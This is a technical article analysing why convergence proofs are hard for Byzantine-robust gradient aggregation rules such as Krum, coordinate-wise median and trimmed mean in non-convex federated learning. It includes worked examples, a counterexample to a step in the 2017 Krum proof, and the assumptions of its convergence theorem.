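# Why Byzantine-robust aggregation rules are hard to prove convergent in non-convex federated learning

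## What a convergence proof has to show when some clients are Byzantine

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the model's parameters to a set of clients, such as mobile phones. Each client uses its own data to compute an update and returns it to the server, which combines the updates, changes the model and starts the next round. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) credits the idea to researchers at Google, who were then testing it on the company's phone keyboard. The paper lists security among the main difficulties of federated learning, because an outsider can reprogram a client's device and control what it sends.

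A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, a term that comes from the "Byzantine generals problem" of 1982. The usual way to combine updates is to average them, but a single Byzantine client can ruin the average, so researchers have proposed a series of replacement aggregation rules since 2017. Whether training with such a rule converges is a separate question, and it is hard to answer for the non-convex losses of neural networks.

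### The training scheme and the threat model

In practice a client often takes many training steps before it reports back. Most of the proofs start from a simpler scheme, distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which every client sends one gradient per round. Let x be the vector of parameters and F_i(x) the average loss of the model on the data of client i. The gradient ∇F_i(x) points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. In each round the server broadcasts x, every honest client i computes a gradient g_i on a small random batch of its data, and the server applies an aggregation rule R to the n vectors it receives:

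x_next = x − γ R(g_1, …, g_n),

where γ is the step size.

Honest clients' gradients differ for two reasons. The first is sampling noise. Client i computes its gradient g_i on a random batch, so g_i equals the true gradient ∇F_i(x) in expectation but has some error in any single draw. Proofs usually assume that the expected squared distance between the two is at most σ², which larger batches make smaller. The second reason is that clients may have different kinds of data. If all clients draw their data from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID, data), their true gradients are the same. If the data are non-IID, for example because one phone belongs to a teenager and another to a lawyer, the true gradients differ however large the batches are, which weakens every guarantee against attackers.

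Of the n clients, up to f are Byzantine. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that these clients know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other clients send, and that they can collude. Chen and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who sees all the data in the system and the random bits that the server draws, and can take over a different set of machines in every round. The server is given an upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients, and the attacker cannot alter what an honest client computes or sends. Few real failures are this malicious. The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data alongside deliberate attacks. The worst-case model covers all of these, so the server does not have to identify which one is occurring.

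A Byzantine client's data may be worthless, so the loss that training should reduce is the average over the honest clients only:

F(x) = (1/(n − f)) × the sum of F_i(x) over honest clients i.

In *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, Liu (2021) recounts Su and Vaidya's result that even for convex losses in a single variable, no algorithm can guarantee the exact minimum of the honest clients' average loss. An algorithm can instead reach the minimum of some weighted average of the honest losses, in which at most n − 2f honest clients are guaranteed a weight bounded away from zero. When the honest losses are identical, as they are with IID data, every such weighted average is the same function, so this limit no longer applies.

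The running example has n = 20 clients, of which f = 4 are Byzantine. The server receives 20 vectors and is given an upper bound of 4 on the number of false ones, but not which ones they are. The guarantee just described would cover 12 of the 16 honest clients.

### Why the server cannot average

Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_n g_n with fixed non-zero weights, and client n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. Two lines suffice:

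g_n = (U − λ_1 g_1 − … − λ_{n−1} g_{n−1}) / λ_n,

hence λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_n g_n = U.

This is the first lemma of Blanchard and colleagues. In the running example, all weights are 1/20, and the attacker sends 20U minus the sum of the other 19 vectors. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset of the clients does not help, because their attacker knows which subset the server will draw.

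A workable rule therefore has to be nonlinear, but not every nonlinear rule works. Blanchard and colleagues show that one natural choice, picking the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, tolerates one Byzantine client but not two. Take the running example in one dimension, with all 16 honest clients sending 0. Three Byzantine clients send 1,000, and the fourth sends 158, roughly the average of all 20 values. The total squared distance to the other vectors is about 2.5 million from 158 and 3.0 million from an honest 0, so the server picks 158. The three values of 1,000 are too far from the rest to be picked themselves, but they move the average away from 0 and close to the fourth Byzantine value.

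### The aggregation rules

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, fixes this by ignoring distant vectors. The server scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses only the vector with the lowest score. With n = 20 and f = 4, it counts 14 neighbours. In the example above, each honest 0 matches 15 others, so it scores 0, while the planted 158 scores about 350,000. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so 20 clients allow for at most 8 attackers.

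Krum keeps only one of the 20 vectors, which discards most of the honest clients' work. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines MultiKrum as the average of the m vectors with the lowest scores, where m can be as large as n − f, or 16 here. Krum is the case m = 1. The 2017 paper analysed a different extension, in which the server runs Krum, sets the chosen vector aside and runs Krum again on the rest. In the running example, that procedure stops after choosing 9 vectors. The two papers also count neighbours differently. Bareilles and colleagues include the point itself among its n − f nearest vectors, which leaves 15 others, compared with 14 in the 2017 paper.

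The remaining rules come from classical statistics. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest; cutting 4 values at each end leaves 12 of the 20. Chen and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the average instead. In their algorithm, the server divides the gradients into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages.

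A small example shows how the rules differ. Five clients each send one number, and one client is Byzantine. The four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10, so their average is 4.

| Rule | Byzantine client sends 84 | Byzantine client sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 3.6 |
| Krum (2 neighbours) | 2 | 2 |
| MultiKrum (m = 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean (one value cut at each end) | 5 | 2.33 |
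| Geometric median | 3 | 2 |

Against the crude attack every robust rule lands within 2 of the honest average, and the plain average misses by 16. When the attacker hides inside the cluster at 1, 2 and 3, the order reverses. The average is now off by only 0.4, and the robust rules are off by between 1.67 and 2, because they treat the honest 10 as the outlier. (The count of neighbours can matter too: with three neighbours instead of two, Krum would choose 3 in the first column.)

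In one dimension, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are the same, but in higher dimensions they can differ. If three honest clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the average. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change even though every client sent a nonzero update.

### Smoothness and stationary points

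To prove anything about a sequence of gradient steps one needs to know that the gradient at x still means something a short distance away. The standard assumption is L-smoothness: the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. It follows that for any two points

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The middle term is the change that the slope at x predicts, and the last term caps how wrong that prediction can be. A large L means sharp bends in the loss and calls for short steps.

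For a convex loss, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. For a non-convex loss, the gradient can also vanish at poor local minima, saddle points and even maxima. Blanchard and colleagues call it "generally hopeless" to prove convergence to a local minimum, even on a single machine with no attacker. Researchers instead try to prove convergence to a stationary point, where ∇F(x) = 0, and in practice they bound the average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² over the rounds t = 0, …, T − 1. If that average is small, at least one round had a small gradient, and a round picked at random has a small one in expectation. The bound does not guarantee a small gradient in the last round, which produces the model most practitioners keep.

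### One step of descent with an aggregation error

Write R for the output of the rule in the current round and

e = R − ∇F(x)

for the aggregation error. Putting x_next = x − γR into the smoothness inequality gives

F(x_next) ≤ F(x) − γ⟨∇F(x), R⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

For any two vectors, 2⟨a, b⟩ = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖². With a = ∇F(x) and b = R, the difference has norm ‖e‖, and the bound becomes

F(x_next) ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² − (γ/2)(1 − Lγ)‖R‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖².

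If γ is at most 1/L, the term with ‖R‖² is zero or negative and can go:

**F(x_next) ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖².**

The loss falls in every round where the error has a smaller norm than the gradient. The derivation doesn't depend on where R came from, so the inequality is useful even when part of the input is hostile. *A Short Note of PAGE* (Li, 2021) states the version with the ‖R‖² term for an arbitrary update vector. That version comes from *PAGE* (2020), a paper on faster gradient estimators that doesn't consider attackers.

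Now add up the inequality over T rounds. The losses on the two sides cancel except for the first and the last, and the last is at least F_min, the lowest value F can take. Dividing by γT/2 leaves

average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(x_0) − F_min)/(γT) + average of ‖e_t‖².

The first term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the loss starts 10 above its minimum and γ = 0.1, the term is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0002 after a million. The second term, the error floor, need not shrink. If ‖e_t‖² averages 0.5, the bound stays above 0.5 however long training continues.

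Training can stall at the floor, so the floor is not just slack in the algebra. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) consider an update whose gradient always carries some error b. If b is constant, the update vanishes where ∇F(x) = −b, so training can stop at a point where the squared gradient is exactly ‖b‖². They also give a worse example, with a one-dimensional loss that equals |x| when |x| is above 1 and is rounded off near zero, and an error that subtracts 2 from every gradient. From any start above 1, the true slope is 1 but the update uses −1, so x and the loss grow without limit. The squared gradient stays at 1, well inside the bound of 4 that the error allows. A model can therefore satisfy a small gradient bound and still be useless if the error is large enough.

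What matters is how the error compares with the gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich split the allowance in two and suppose that the squared bias is at most m‖∇F(x)‖² + ζ², with m below 1. If e obeys such a bound, the summed inequality turns into

(1 − m) × average of ‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(x_0) − F_min)/(γT) + ζ².

The part of the error proportional to the gradient only slows training; with m = 1/2, the guarantee takes twice as many rounds. The constant part, ζ², limits how small a gradient the proof can guarantee. The 2017 definition of resilience, which keeps the expected output within an angle of the gradient, requires the error to be proportional to the gradient. This is hard to satisfy near a stationary point, where the gradient shrinks but the sampling noise does not.

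### Why the aggregation error is hard to control

Ordinary SGD has an aggregation error as well, and it converges. Suppose all n clients are honest and the server averages. Then e is pure sampling noise, with expectation zero and expected squared length at most σ²/n. Put straight into the descent inequality, it would leave a floor of σ²/n. The textbook proof does better because it takes the expectation before it bounds the inner product. The noise then drops out of ⟨∇F(x), R⟩ and survives only in the last term of the smoothness inequality, where it carries a factor γ²:

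E[F(x_next)] ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (Lγ²/2)(σ²/n).

After summing and dividing, the noise contributes Lγσ²/n. A step size proportional to 1/√T sends both this and the first term to zero, so noise slows convergence but doesn't limit the final accuracy. A bias, meaning an error with nonzero expectation, has a factor of γ instead of γ² before the division, so no choice of step size removes it. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) gives the same split in a one-step inequality for step sizes up to 1/L.

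For a robust rule it helps to divide e at the honest average ḡ, the mean of the vectors that the honest clients sent:

e = (R − ḡ) + (ḡ − ∇F(x)).

The first bracket is the rule's departure from the honest average, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses e for this part alone. The second is ordinary noise, with expected squared length at most σ²/16 in the running example. The paper's one-step bound multiplies the noise of ḡ by γ² but the departure by a factor of order γ, so a convergence proof depends on controlling the departure.

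The gradient noise does not cancel in expectation, and Krum is the clearest example. With IID data, the gradient of an honest client fixed in advance has expectation ∇F(x). But Krum picks a client based on the gradients already drawn, so the expectation of the chosen vector is no longer the expectation of any particular client's vector. Medians and trimmed means have the same problem in each coordinate, because the noise determines which values are used.

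Robust rules can be biased even when there is no attacker. Suppose that in some coordinate each of 20 honest gradients is 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, as can happen when only a few training examples affect a parameter. The true gradient is 1, which is also the expected value of the average, but the median is 0 in all but a few rounds in a million. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, observed that theory had almost entirely neglected robust rules when no client is Byzantine. Ruan and colleagues regard the resulting bias as a drawback that comes with the defence.

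An attacker can bias the median in the same direction every round. Suppose the 16 honest values in a coordinate are Gaussian around the true gradient with standard deviation σ, and the 4 Byzantine clients send enormous positive numbers. The median of all 20 values is then midway between the 10th and 11th smallest honest values, instead of the 8th and 9th. On average this raises the output by about 0.31σ, in every coordinate and every round. The squared bias is about 0.1σ², which is not much more than the σ²/16 variance from noise in the honest average. A smaller step size suppresses that noise, because its direction changes each round, but not the bias, which always has the same direction.

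The attacker's influence also builds up from round to round. The parameters x_t depend on what Byzantine clients sent earlier. If the clients reuse a fixed set of data, x_t depends on those data too, and one cannot treat the honest gradients at x_t as fresh random draws. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that clients draw new samples in every round. Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues keep the data fixed, so they have to prove that the aggregate is close to the true gradient at all parameter vectors at once. The bound then holds wherever the attacker steers the model.

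## The 2017 resilience theorem for Krum

A convergence proof for Krum has to control the output in each round and then combine the results across rounds. Blanchard and colleagues define (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, a property of the output in a single round, and prove that Krum has it if the honest gradients are accurate enough. In a separate theorem, they prove convergence for any rule with that property.

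### The definition

Fix the parameters x in one round and write g for the true gradient ∇F(x). The honest clients draw their gradients independently from one distribution with mean g. The Byzantine clients choose their vectors with full knowledge of these draws, and if one of them sends nothing, the server counts its vector as zero. Let α be an angle of at least 0° and less than 90°. A rule with output R is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if two conditions hold, whichever f of the n positions the Byzantine clients occupy:

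(i) ⟨E R, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0;

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖R‖^r is at most a linear combination of products of moments of an honest gradient, where the orders of the moments in each product add up to r.

The s-th moment of an honest gradient g_1 is E‖g_1‖^s. For r = 2, condition (ii) allows a multiple of E‖g_1‖² plus a multiple of (E‖g_1‖)², where neither multiple may depend on what the attacker sends.

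Condition (i) guarantees that a step makes progress to first order, lowering the expected loss by γ⟨E R, g⟩ ≥ γ(1 − sin α)‖g‖². With α = 30°, this bound is half the decrease the exact gradient would give. But (i) restricts only the mean of R. Suppose an attacker could make the output g + Mu in half of the rounds and g − Mu in the other half, where u is a unit vector and M is very large. The mean would be exactly g, but training would still jump wildly. Condition (ii) rules this out by bounding the second moment of R, which would grow with M². This bound also controls the curvature term in the smoothness inequality, and the convergence theorem needs bounds on the third and fourth moments to keep the parameters bounded.

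To establish (i), it is enough to show that E R lies close to g. If ‖E R − g‖ ≤ ρ for some ρ smaller than ‖g‖, then

⟨E R, g⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨E R − g, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − ρ‖g‖,

which is condition (i) with sin α = ρ/‖g‖. Picture a ball of radius ρ around the tip of g. A line from the origin that just touches the ball makes an angle α with g, so every vector that ends inside the ball points within α of the true gradient. If ρ is larger than ‖g‖, the ball contains the origin, and the expected update may point backwards.

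The reverse does not hold, because condition (i) only requires the component of E R along g to be at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖ and does not limit the component across g. With α = 30°, a vector that extends ½‖g‖ along g and 10‖g‖ across it satisfies (i), although it points 87° away from g. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a 2019 system for Byzantine-resilient training, wrongly treat this inner-product bound as a guarantee that the output lies in the cone of angle α. The error does not matter for Krum, because the 2017 proof aims to show that E R lies in the ball, which does guarantee the angle.

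### The theorem and its proof

One could protect the server by examining every subset of n − f vectors and using the most tightly packed one. The running example has 4,845 such subsets, and the number grows exponentially with n. Krum instead uses only the 190 distances between pairs of vectors.

Here σ² is the noise variance of an honest gradient, over all coordinates together. (Blanchard and colleagues write this as dσ², where d is the number of coordinates.) Their Proposition 1 requires n > 2f + 2 and

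η(n, f) σ < ‖g‖,

with

η(n, f)² = 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

Krum is then (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with sin α = η(n, f)σ/‖g‖. For condition (i), the proof has to show that E R lies within ησ of g.

Blanchard and colleagues compare Krum's output R with A, the average of the honest vectors among the chosen vector's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, rather than directly with g. In the running example there are 14 neighbours, of which at most 4 are Byzantine, so A averages at least 10 honest vectors. They take the expected value of A to be g, which lets them replace ‖E R − g‖² with ‖E(R − A)‖². By Jensen's inequality, ‖E(R − A)‖² is at most E‖R − A‖². The proof then has two cases.

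**Krum picks an honest vector g_i.** The squared distance from g_i to A is at most the average squared distance from g_i to its honest neighbours. Two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of 2σ², because their variances add, and the nearest vectors are no farther away than the average one. For any fixed client i, the expected squared distance to A is therefore at most 2σ². Which client Krum picks depends on the sampled gradients, so the proof sums this bound over all n − f honest clients, which gives 32σ² in the running example.

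**Krum picks a Byzantine vector.** This is the harder case, since the vector can be anything and can depend on the honest draws. But it must have won the comparison of scores. For every honest client i,

sum of squared distances from R to its honest neighbours ≤ score of R ≤ score of g_i.

The squared distances from g_i to its honest neighbours contribute at most 14 × 2σ² to its score in expectation. Up to 4 of its neighbours may be Byzantine, and the attacker influences their distances. Of the 19 other vectors, 14 are neighbours of g_i and 5 are not. Only 4 clients are Byzantine, so at least one of the 5 non-neighbours is honest, and every Byzantine neighbour is at least as close to g_i as that honest vector. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median in one dimension, which always has an honest value on either side as long as most clients are honest.

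Which honest vector that is depends on the draws. The authors bound its squared distance by the sum over all 15 other honest clients, which is 15 × 2σ² in expectation. Dividing by the number of honest neighbours of R, which is at least 10, gives

(14 + 4 × 15)/10 × 2σ² = 14.8σ².

They then count this once for each of the 4 Byzantine clients, for a total of 59.2σ². Adding the two cases gives η² = 32 + 59.2 = 91.2.

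Condition (ii) follows from the same comparison of scores. Whatever the attacker sends, the length of the chosen vector is at most a constant times the sum of the honest vectors' lengths. When that sum is raised to the power r and expanded, the expectation of each term is a product of moments, as the definition requires, because the honest gradients are independent.

### How accurate the honest gradients must be

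With η² = 91.2, η is about 9.5, so the theorem applies only if the standard deviation of the noise is below about a tenth of the gradient's norm. η² depends heavily on f. With 20 clients, it rises from 40 at f = 0 to 808 at f = 8, the largest f that Krum allows.

Adding clients does not help either. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the attackers' share is the same as in the running example, but η² rises to about 1,300. The proof therefore requires every client to become more accurate as more clients join, even though the noise of a plain average would shrink.

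A client can reduce its noise by using a larger batch. If the gradient on a single example has variance σ_1², a batch of b examples has variance σ_1²/b, and the condition becomes

b > η² σ_1²/‖g‖².

If the gradient's norm equals the noise of a single example early in training, each client in the running example needs 92 examples per round. When the gradient shrinks to a tenth of that size, each client needs about 9,100, and at a hundredth, about 912,000. The required batch grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero. With a fixed batch size and noise that does not vanish, the theorem therefore stops applying before training reaches its goal, a stationary point. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that when ‖g‖ is below ησ, Byzantine clients may use the noise to bias the server's choice.

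*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the requirement the variance-to-norm condition. It can hold throughout training only if the noise vanishes along with the gradient, which may happen when a model fits every training example exactly. For differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its gradient so that the server learns little about individual examples. The paper proves that no aggregation rule then meets the condition everywhere, because the gradient becomes arbitrarily small near a stationary point while the added noise stays the same size.

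They propose to require the condition only where the gradient's norm is above a threshold. Their convergence guarantee then bounds the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T rounds by the larger of the squared threshold and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T, so it doesn't show that the gradient shrinks below the threshold. For Krum in the running example, the threshold is about 9.5σ with the original constant.

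The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary. Guerraoui and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 15 clients, of which 3 or 6 were Byzantine, and often reached reasonable accuracy even where the relaxed condition failed. Without privacy noise, batch size had a negligible effect, even under attack. So the proof needs the batches of many thousands calculated above, but real attacks may be much weaker than the worst case.

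The size of η is also a poor guide to which rule is safest. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved the same kind of theorem for three median-based rules, including one that averages the n − f values nearest the median in each coordinate. They also trained a neural network on handwritten digits with 20 clients. In one test, 6 of the clients sent the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10^20. The table lists their results beside the constants for 20 clients.

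| Rule | η for f = 4 | η for f = 6 | Result under the attack (f = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9.5 | 14.4 | Slower, but same final accuracy |
| Geometric median | 10.7 | 13.1 | Poor solution |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.0 | 3.7 | Poor solution |
| Mean around the median | 12.6 | 11.8 | Same as with no attack |

For f = 6, the coordinate-wise median failed with by far the best constant, while Krum succeeded with the worst. This does not contradict the theorems, because the noise may have been too large for them to apply. Oddly, the constant η for the coordinate-wise median and the mean around the median falls when the number of attackers rises from 4 to 6, although more attackers cannot make a rule safer. This happens because all these proofs use a crude bound on the error of one honest vector, the sum over all n − f honest vectors, which has fewer terms when f is larger.

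### Krum's neighbours depend on the draws

One step in the 2017 preprint does not hold as written. Each honest gradient has mean g, and Blanchard and colleagues infer that A, the average of the chosen vector's honest neighbours, also has mean g. This would follow if the neighbours were a fixed set of clients, but the gradients determine both which vector is chosen and which vectors are near it. A therefore averages only the honest gradients that are close to the chosen vector, so its mean need not be g.

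The step ‖E R − g‖² ≤ ‖E(R − A)‖² can fail even when the noise is small enough for the theorem. Take the running example in one dimension, and let each honest gradient be 109 with probability 1/10 and 99 otherwise. Then g = 100 and σ = 3, so ησ is about 29, well below ‖g‖. The four Byzantine clients all send 99. In more than 99% of rounds, at least 15 of the 20 vectors equal 99, so Krum picks 99 and all 14 of its neighbours are 99 too. R and A are then equal, so E(R − A) is almost exactly zero. But E R is almost exactly 99, one unit away from g, so the left side of the inequality is about 1 while the right side is close to 0.

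The theorem's conclusion survives in this example, because an error of 1 is far smaller than the 29 that it allows. It also survives in general. A direct repair is to add the missing distance between A and g. The squared distance from A to g is at most the average of ‖g_j − g‖² over the honest neighbours j. There are at least n − 2f − 2 of these, and their sum is at most the sum over all honest clients, so

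E‖A − g‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f − 2) × σ².

This is 1.6σ² in the running example. By the triangle inequality,

‖E R − g‖ ≤ ‖E(R − A)‖ + ‖E(A − g)‖ ≤ (9.55 + 1.26)σ,

or about 10.8σ. The theorem holds with a constant roughly 13% larger.

A better repair replaces A with the honest average ḡ. Which clients are honest does not depend on the draws, so the mean of ḡ is exactly g and the difficulty disappears. What remains is the distance from R to ḡ. For every honest neighbour j of the chosen vector,

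‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ 2‖R − g_j‖² + 2‖g_j − ḡ‖².

Average this over the honest neighbours, of which there are at least 10. The squared distances ‖R − g_j‖² add up to at most the winning score, and the winning score is no higher than that of any honest client, which is at most 14 × 2σ² = 28σ² in expectation. The squared distances ‖g_j − ḡ‖² add up to at most 15σ² in expectation, even over all 16 honest clients. Hence

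E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ (2/10)(28 + 15)σ² = 8.6σ²,

and in general

E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ 2(3(n − f) − 5)/(n − 2f − 2) × σ².

This is smaller than the original η²σ² whenever there is at least one attacker (f ≥ 1), so Proposition 1 is true in that case with the constant Blanchard and colleagues gave. In the running example, the noise can be up to a third of the gradient's norm instead of a tenth, and the smallest sufficient batch early in training falls from 92 examples to 9. The new constant also stays roughly the same as clients join. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, it is 8.1 instead of 1,300. The batch must still grow without limit as the gradient shrinks, because only the factor in front of σ²/‖g‖² has changed.

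The counterexample and both repairs are derived here directly from the definitions, but parts of the argument have already been published. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) bounds E‖R − g‖² for Krum, which requires accounting for the distance between A and g. It bounds the expected square of that distance by (n − f)σ², which in the running example is ten times looser than the bound above, and does not describe the 2017 step as an error. For n = 20 and f = 4, its bound on E‖R − g‖² is 214σ². Substituting this into the descent inequality gives convergence down to an error floor of that size, with no condition on the ratio of noise to gradient.

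Later work, such as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), bounds how far Krum's output can be from the honest average for every possible input. Bareilles and colleagues note that such a bound implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience.

The step went unremarked elsewhere. *Brief Announcement*, a short conference paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, restates the theorem and refers to the preprint for the proof. The published referee reports on the 2017 conference paper by Blanchard and colleagues do not mention the step, and one of the three referees wrote that they had not verified the analysis. The AggregaThor *Supplementary proofs* repeat the step for MultiKrum. They also apply the comparison of scores to the worst-ranked of the m chosen vectors, which is a problem because only the best-ranked one is sure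 to score no higher than every honest vector.

The preprint's theorem for repeated runs of Krum has a related gap. Blanchard and colleagues apply Proposition 1 again to the vectors that remain after each run. But after the first removal, the remaining honest vectors are no longer independent draws from the original distribution, because the server has removed a vector from a dense part of the cluster. They also assume that η shrinks as vectors are removed, which they claim only for large n. In the running example, η² rises from 91.2 in the first run to 152 in the ninth and last, when 12 vectors are left.

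### What identical distributions contribute

The proof relies on IID data in two places. All honest gradients have the same mean g, so any honest vector is a noisy copy of the right answer. And two honest vectors differ only by sampling noise, which is why their expected squared distance is 2σ². If clients have different data, the distance becomes

E‖g_i − g_j‖² = 2σ² + ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖²,

and larger batches reduce only the term 2σ².

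Without identical distributions, the theorem can fail even with no sampling noise. Suppose that, in one dimension, 10 of the 16 honest clients have a true gradient of −1 and the other 6 have a true gradient of 2, so the honest average is 0.125. The four Byzantine clients send −1, which makes 14 vectors at −1 and 6 at 2. Each vector at −1 has 13 neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 3, for a score of 9, while each vector at 2 scores 81, so Krum picks −1. Since σ = 0, the condition ησ < ‖g‖ holds, but ⟨E R, g⟩ = −0.125, so the update raises the honest clients' average loss. The 2017 proof easily handles the case where Krum picks an honest vector, but that case is harder here because an honest vector can point in the opposite direction to the honest average.

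The comparison with ḡ does extend to such data. Let G² be the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean. Repeating the argument with the winning score bounded by the average honest score gives, for n = 20 and f = 4,

‖E R − g‖² ≤ 8.6σ² + 9.2G².

This bound gives condition (i) only if ‖g‖ exceeds about 3G, even when every client computes its gradient without noise. This is impossible near a stationary point of the average loss unless the clients' own gradients also vanish there.

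Blanchard and colleagues exclude differences in data between honest workers from the theorem by counting biased data among the causes of Byzantine failure. A phone whose owner writes unusual messages therefore counts toward f, the number of attackers the theorem allows.

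## The fourth-moment condition in the 2017 convergence theorem

Krum's resilience is a property of a single round. Proposition 2 of Blanchard and colleagues extends it to the whole of training. It shows that, under five assumptions, the gradient ∇F(x_t) of a model trained with Krum tends to zero with probability 1. This is stronger than a bound on the average gradient because it also covers the last model. One of the assumptions bounds the moments of the honest gradients up to the fourth, whereas most proofs about SGD need only a bound on the variance.

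The argument adapts Bottou's (1998) proof for single-machine SGD in *Online Algorithms and Stochastic Approximations*. Bottou corrected part of the proof in October 2012 and slightly changed the assumptions. The revised text, *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations*, contains the same condition on the second to fourth moments.

### The five assumptions

1. The loss F has three continuous derivatives and is never negative.
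2. The step sizes γ_t add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
3. Honest gradients are unbiased, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 there are constants A_r and B_r such that E‖g_1‖^r ≤ A_r + B_r‖x‖^r.
4. There is an angle α below 90° such that ησ(x) ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖ sin α at every x, where σ(x) is the noise level at x.
5. Outside some radius √D, the gradient's norm stays above a positive constant, and the angle between x and ∇F(x) is at most β, with α + β < 90°.

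Step sizes of 1/t satisfy Assumption 2, but a constant step size does not. Assumption 5 means that far from the origin the gradient points roughly outward, so a descent step moves back toward the origin. Bottou warns that neural networks can violate this kind of condition, because a sigmoid unit is almost flat for large inputs. One remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖x‖² to the loss. If the rest of the loss has a gradient of norm at most M, Assumption 5 holds once ‖x‖ exceeds M/(λ sin β).

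Assumption 4 extends the accuracy requirement from the resilience theorem to every point. Bottou's revised list has the first three assumptions and a weaker form of the fifth, but nothing like Assumption 4, although Blanchard and colleagues describe their first four assumptions as the same as Bottou's.

### Keeping the parameters in a bounded region

The first stage of the proof shows that the parameters cannot drift off to infinity. It tracks the quantity

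u = (‖x‖² − D)² outside radius √D, and u = 0 inside.

Write a = ‖x‖² − D. A step x_next = x − γR changes ‖x‖² by −2γ⟨x, R⟩ + γ²‖R‖². If x and x_next are both outside the radius, squaring gives

u_next − u = −4γa⟨x, R⟩ + 2γ²a‖R‖² + 4γ²⟨x, R⟩² − 4γ³⟨x, R⟩‖R‖² + γ⁴‖R‖⁴.

Since |⟨x, R⟩| ≤ ‖x‖‖R‖, the last three terms are at most 4γ²‖x‖²‖R‖², 4γ³‖x‖‖R‖³ and γ⁴‖R‖⁴. The theorem needs the fourth-moment condition only because the proof uses the second, third and fourth moments of R to bound the expected change in u.

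Condition (ii) of resilience bounds the moments of R by those of an honest gradient, and Assumption 3 bounds those in terms of ‖x‖. Every term with a factor γ² or smaller then grows no faster than ‖x‖⁴, which is at most a constant plus a multiple of u. For some constants A and B,

E[u_next] ≤ u − 4γa⟨x, E R⟩ + γ²(A + Bu).

Outside the radius, the gradient is within an angle β of x and E R is within an angle α of the gradient, so E R is less than 90° from x and the average step leads inwards. The last term can increase u, but only by amounts with a finite sum, because the sum of the squared step sizes is finite. By a theorem on quasi-martingales, a non-negative random sequence converges with probability 1 if its expected increases have a finite sum. So u converges. If its limit were positive, the inward pull would be at least a fixed multiple of γ_t in every late round and would add up to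 infinity. This is impossible because u cannot fall below zero, so u tends to zero and the parameters stay bounded.

This step needs E R to lie within an angle α of the gradient, which condition (i) alone does not guarantee, although Blanchard and colleagues state that their convergence analysis relies only on Krum's resilience. For example, suppose α = 30° and β = 45°, and E R extends ½‖∇F‖ along the gradient and ‖∇F‖ perpendicular to it, on the side away from x. Condition (i) holds, but E R is 108° from x, so the average step leads outwards. Krum avoids this problem because E R lies in a ball of radius ησ around the gradient. Applying the proof to another resilient rule requires checking the angle separately.

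### How Krum limits its own moments

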